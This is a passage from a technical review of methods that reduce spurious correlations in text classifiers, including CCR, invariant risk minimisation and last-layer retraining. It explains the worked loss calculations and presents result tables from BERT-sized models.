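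NFL assumes that the pretrained model does not already link the cue to the label. That assumption is plausible for "book" and "movie", but less so for the names of groups that are often targets of abuse.

*Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective* (Zhou and Zhu, 2024) uses disentanglement to make last-layer retraining more effective. Its method, CCR, fine-tunes BERT with a penalty that makes the numbers in the encoding less correlated with one another. It then freezes the encoder and trains a new last layer, giving more weight to examples that the original classifier got wrong, which stand in for the rare groups. This retraining is also meant to favour "causal" features, which are numbers in the encoding that are necessary and sufficient for the prediction.

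CCR reached a worst-group accuracy of 75.2% on MNLI and 70.7% on CivilComments, about the same as last-layer retraining with group labels. The researchers also tested it on Yelp reviews that a program had rewritten in the style of Shakespeare for high ratings and Hemingway for low ones:

| Components | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard training | 85.0 |
| Decorrelation | 86.6 |
| Causal feature selection | 85.8 |
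| Weighting | 85.7 |
| Decorrelation and weighting | 87.0 |
| All three | 88.7 |

Decorrelation helped more than either of the other components alone. The differences are small, however, and each figure comes from a single run.

The causal part of the method is open to doubt. Joshi and colleagues define necessity by asking whether the correct label would change if the text changed. Zhou and Zhu ask whether the classifier's output would change if one number in the encoding were set to zero, and a number that records a shortcut can easily meet that condition. Zhou and Zhu's published formula does not measure necessity either. It gives a number the highest possible score of 1 when the classifier assigns full probability to the right label with or without that number, even though the classifier does not need it. The formula as printed rewards predictions that do not depend on any single number,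 which may improve robustness for a different reason.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) replaces labels for Z with a comparison of several training sources, which the literature calls environments. It relies on the idea that a spurious correlation is likely to be stronger in some sources than in others. IRM looks for an encoding Φ and a classifier w that solve

minimise Σ_e R_e(w ∘ Φ), where w must be the best classifier on Φ in every environment e,

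and R_e is the expected loss in environment e. Kamath and colleagues explain that, for squared error and logistic loss, this constraint requires the expected label for a given encoding to be the same in every environment. An encoding that records genre violates it if dramas have 90% positive reviews on one website and 80% on another.

Solving this problem exactly is too hard for a large model, because each candidate encoding requires finding the best classifier in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed a practical version, IRMv1. The model f outputs a score, and an imaginary multiplier w rescales it. Training minimises

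Σ_e [ R_e(f) + λ ( slope of R_e(w · f) at w = 1 )² ].

If larger or smaller scores would lower the loss in some environment, the slope there is not zero and the model incurs a penalty.

The earlier example from Kamath and colleagues, with a stable feature that is right 75% of the time and a cue that is right 90% of the time in one environment and 80% in the other, shows how this works. The label and both features are +1 or −1, and the loss is half the squared error. If the score is c times the cue, the slopes are

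c² − 0.8c and c² − 0.6c.

When the score is c times the cue, the slope is zero at c = 0.8 in the first environment and at c = 0.6 in the second, so only c = 0 makes both slopes zero. At c = 0.7 the slopes are −0.07 and +0.07. If the score is instead 0.5 times the stable feature, both slopes are zero. The cue at c = 0.7 still has the lower loss summed over the two environments, 0.51 against 0.75, and its squared slopes add up to only 0.0098. The penalty weight λ therefore has to be about 25 before the stable feature has the lower total of loss and penalty.

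When the cue agrees with the label only 10% of the time, the exact IRM solution still has a loss of 0.375. The loss of standard training rises to 0.985, which is worse than the loss of 0.5 from always giving a score of zero.

The practical version can fail even in such a simple setting. Kamath and colleagues changed the agreement to 90% for the stable feature and 80% and 75% for the cue. After a reversal, the loss was 0.18 for exact IRM, 0.28 for standard training and 0.38 for the version with a linear multiplier, on which IRMv1 is based. All three still predicted the same labels, so the failure was in their confidence, not their accuracy. Adding more environments does not solve the problem.

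IRM needs environments in which the correlation between cue and label varies while the relation between the useful features and the label stays the same. If the correlation is the same in two environments, IRM cannot distinguish the cue from a useful feature. Grunenwald and colleagues add that in anti-causal tasks, each label must also have the same frequency in every environment. If 50% of reviews are positive on one website and 80% on another, the same review should get different probabilities of being positive on the two sites, which IRM's constraint does not allow.

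**Earlier results.** Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021), in *IRM—when it works and when it doesn't*, tested IRM on inference tasks of increasing realism. On an artificial task with one-letter "sentences", standard training scored 0% after the correlation reversed and IRM scored 100%. They then fine-tuned BERT on real sentence pairs from SNLI with an artificial marker for each label, which was correct in 70% of cases in one environment and 90% in the other:

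| Model | Marker correct in 80% of test pairs | 33% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without markers | 90.0 | 89.3 | 88.9 |
| Standard training | 93.5 | 85.2 | 79.2 |
| IRM | 92.3 | 87.2 | 83.5 |

IRM recovered a little less than half of the loss at 0%. Standard training lost less here than in the artificial task, because the sentences themselves predicted the label better than the marker did.

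For natural shortcuts, Dranker and colleagues created the environments with a model given only the suspected cue. They grouped the training pairs by whether this model's prediction was right, wrong or uncertain, then mixed the groups in different proportions. IRM's improvement over standard training was small and varied considerably between runs. IRM tended to help when the shortcut was strong and common and the training set was large. Otherwise, standard training did better. Grunenwald and colleagues report that IRM also brought little benefit with MNLI's natural genres as environments, which fits its record on WILDS.

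**Nine controlled settings.** Grunenwald and colleagues asked whether the origin of a shortcut explains this mixed record. They created shortcuts in three ways: by letting the label determine an inserted word, through a hidden common cause, and by selecting which texts entered the data. Each shortcut was stronger in one training environment than in the other and reversed in the test. The tasks were to predict whether a book review was helpful, the topic of a news article, and whether a plot description belonged to a thriller or a romance. The table gives accuracy after the reversal, for standard training and then for IRM:

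| Origin of the shortcut | Helpfulness | News topic | Film genre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 11.7 → 67.2 | 41.7 → 79.8 | 14.7 → 72.8 |
| Hidden common cause | 50.1 → 63.8 | 24.4 → 69.9 | 62.2 → 69.1 |
| Selection | 54.4 → 72.1 | 75.6 → 83.6 | 20.9 → 70.1 |

Along with these gains, IRM lost up to 11.7 points on data like the training data. Since DistilBERT stayed frozen, the whole gain came from weighting the same 768 numbers differently, which agrees with the results on last-layer retraining. The experiment also shows a limit of NFL, which is that the last layer can still use a strong cue when the encoder is unchanged. Standard training here amounts to the frozen version of NFL, and it scored as low as 12%.

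The gains may be smaller in practice. The researchers chose λ by accuracy on shifted data, which a developer would not normally have, although the results were similar for most values they tried. In the first set of tests, they also gave 20% of the training texts a wrong label to make the cue more reliable than the text. In a separate series without wrong labels, standard training did better than IRM on news topics, 80.7% against 73.3%. It was ahead in every test in that series with a hidden common cause, which contradicts the main results for that kind of shortcut, and the paper does not explain the difference.

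Grunenwald and colleagues tested IRM on a more natural shortcut, gender, using biographies from Bias in Bios for ten pairs of professions, each with one typically male and one typically female profession. In the two training environments, 99% and 80% of the people had the gender typical of their profession; in the test set, nobody did. A quarter of the training labels were wrong. Average accuracy was 43% with standard training and 79% with IRM. The gain was larger for the five pairs with the most similar biographies (28% to 72%) than for the five least similar pairs (58% to 85%), probably because gender is a more useful cue when the texts are otherwise hard to tell apart.

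The actors' names that they inserted into film reviews were harder to handle, since DistilBERT may already associate an actor with certain kinds of film:

| Method | No inserted name | Name matches the label | Name conflicts with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 75.9 | 87.0 | 57.4 |
| IRM, λ = 100 | 71.6 | 72.6 | 67.1 |

IRM made the results more even but lowered overall accuracy from 73.9% to 70.4%. With λ = 10, overall accuracy was 74.5%, but the classifier still relied considerably on the names. The strong penalty also overcorrected in positive reviews, where a name that suggested a negative label raised accuracy by 5 points. In negative reviews, a name that suggested a positive label still lowered accuracy by 15 points. Averaging over the two classes therefore hides part of the remaining dependence.

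### Larger language models

All these text experiments used models about the size of BERT, so they don't show how the methods compare on current language models. Larger models still use shortcuts, as they did in the tests with combined cues and the sycophancy experiment described earlier.

Some evidence suggests that simple methods will remain useful. Izmailov and colleagues found that models with higher ordinary accuracy generally had higher worst-group accuracy after last-layer retraining. In the NFL experiments, pretrained models with better initial encodings had smaller gaps between correlated and uncorrelated data. But a model that answers a prompt in words has no separate classification layer for the task. A developer would have to train one on the model's encodings, or change the model or the prompt.

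### What each method requires

The methods differ as much in the information they require as in their accuracy:

| Method | Information needed besides the main labels |
|---|---|
| Balancing, weighting by group, group DRO | Z for every training text |
| Group-conditional DRO | A rough grouping of the training texts, and Z for validation texts |
| Last-layer retraining | Z for a small set that contains every combination of Y and Z |
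| NFL | A pretrained model that does not already link the cue to the label |
| CCR | No labels for Z in training, but the original classifier's errors must point to the rare groups |
| IRM | Sources in which the cue's correlation with the label differs |
| Masks over BERT | Texts that agree on one factor and differ on the other |
| Concept erasure | Usually Z for enough texts to estimate its directions |

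Kirichenko and colleagues point out that nearly all methods for spurious correlations use group labels to choose their settings, even if they do not train on them. They argue that anyone who has such labels should also train on them. Last-layer retraining does this with little compute, so separation methods that need the same labels should have to outperform it. Few studies of separation make this comparison. Holstege and colleagues compared joint subspace estimation with group weighting of the last layer on MNLI, and weighting did better.

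Separation has a clearer advantage when the data contains none of the rare combinations. If every professor is male and every nurse female, the data can't be balanced, group DRO has no examples for the rare groups, and IRM has no variation between sources to use. Last-layer retraining would need new biographies. SHIFT still improved the classifier in this situation because it relies on a person's judgement instead of examples of the rare combinations.
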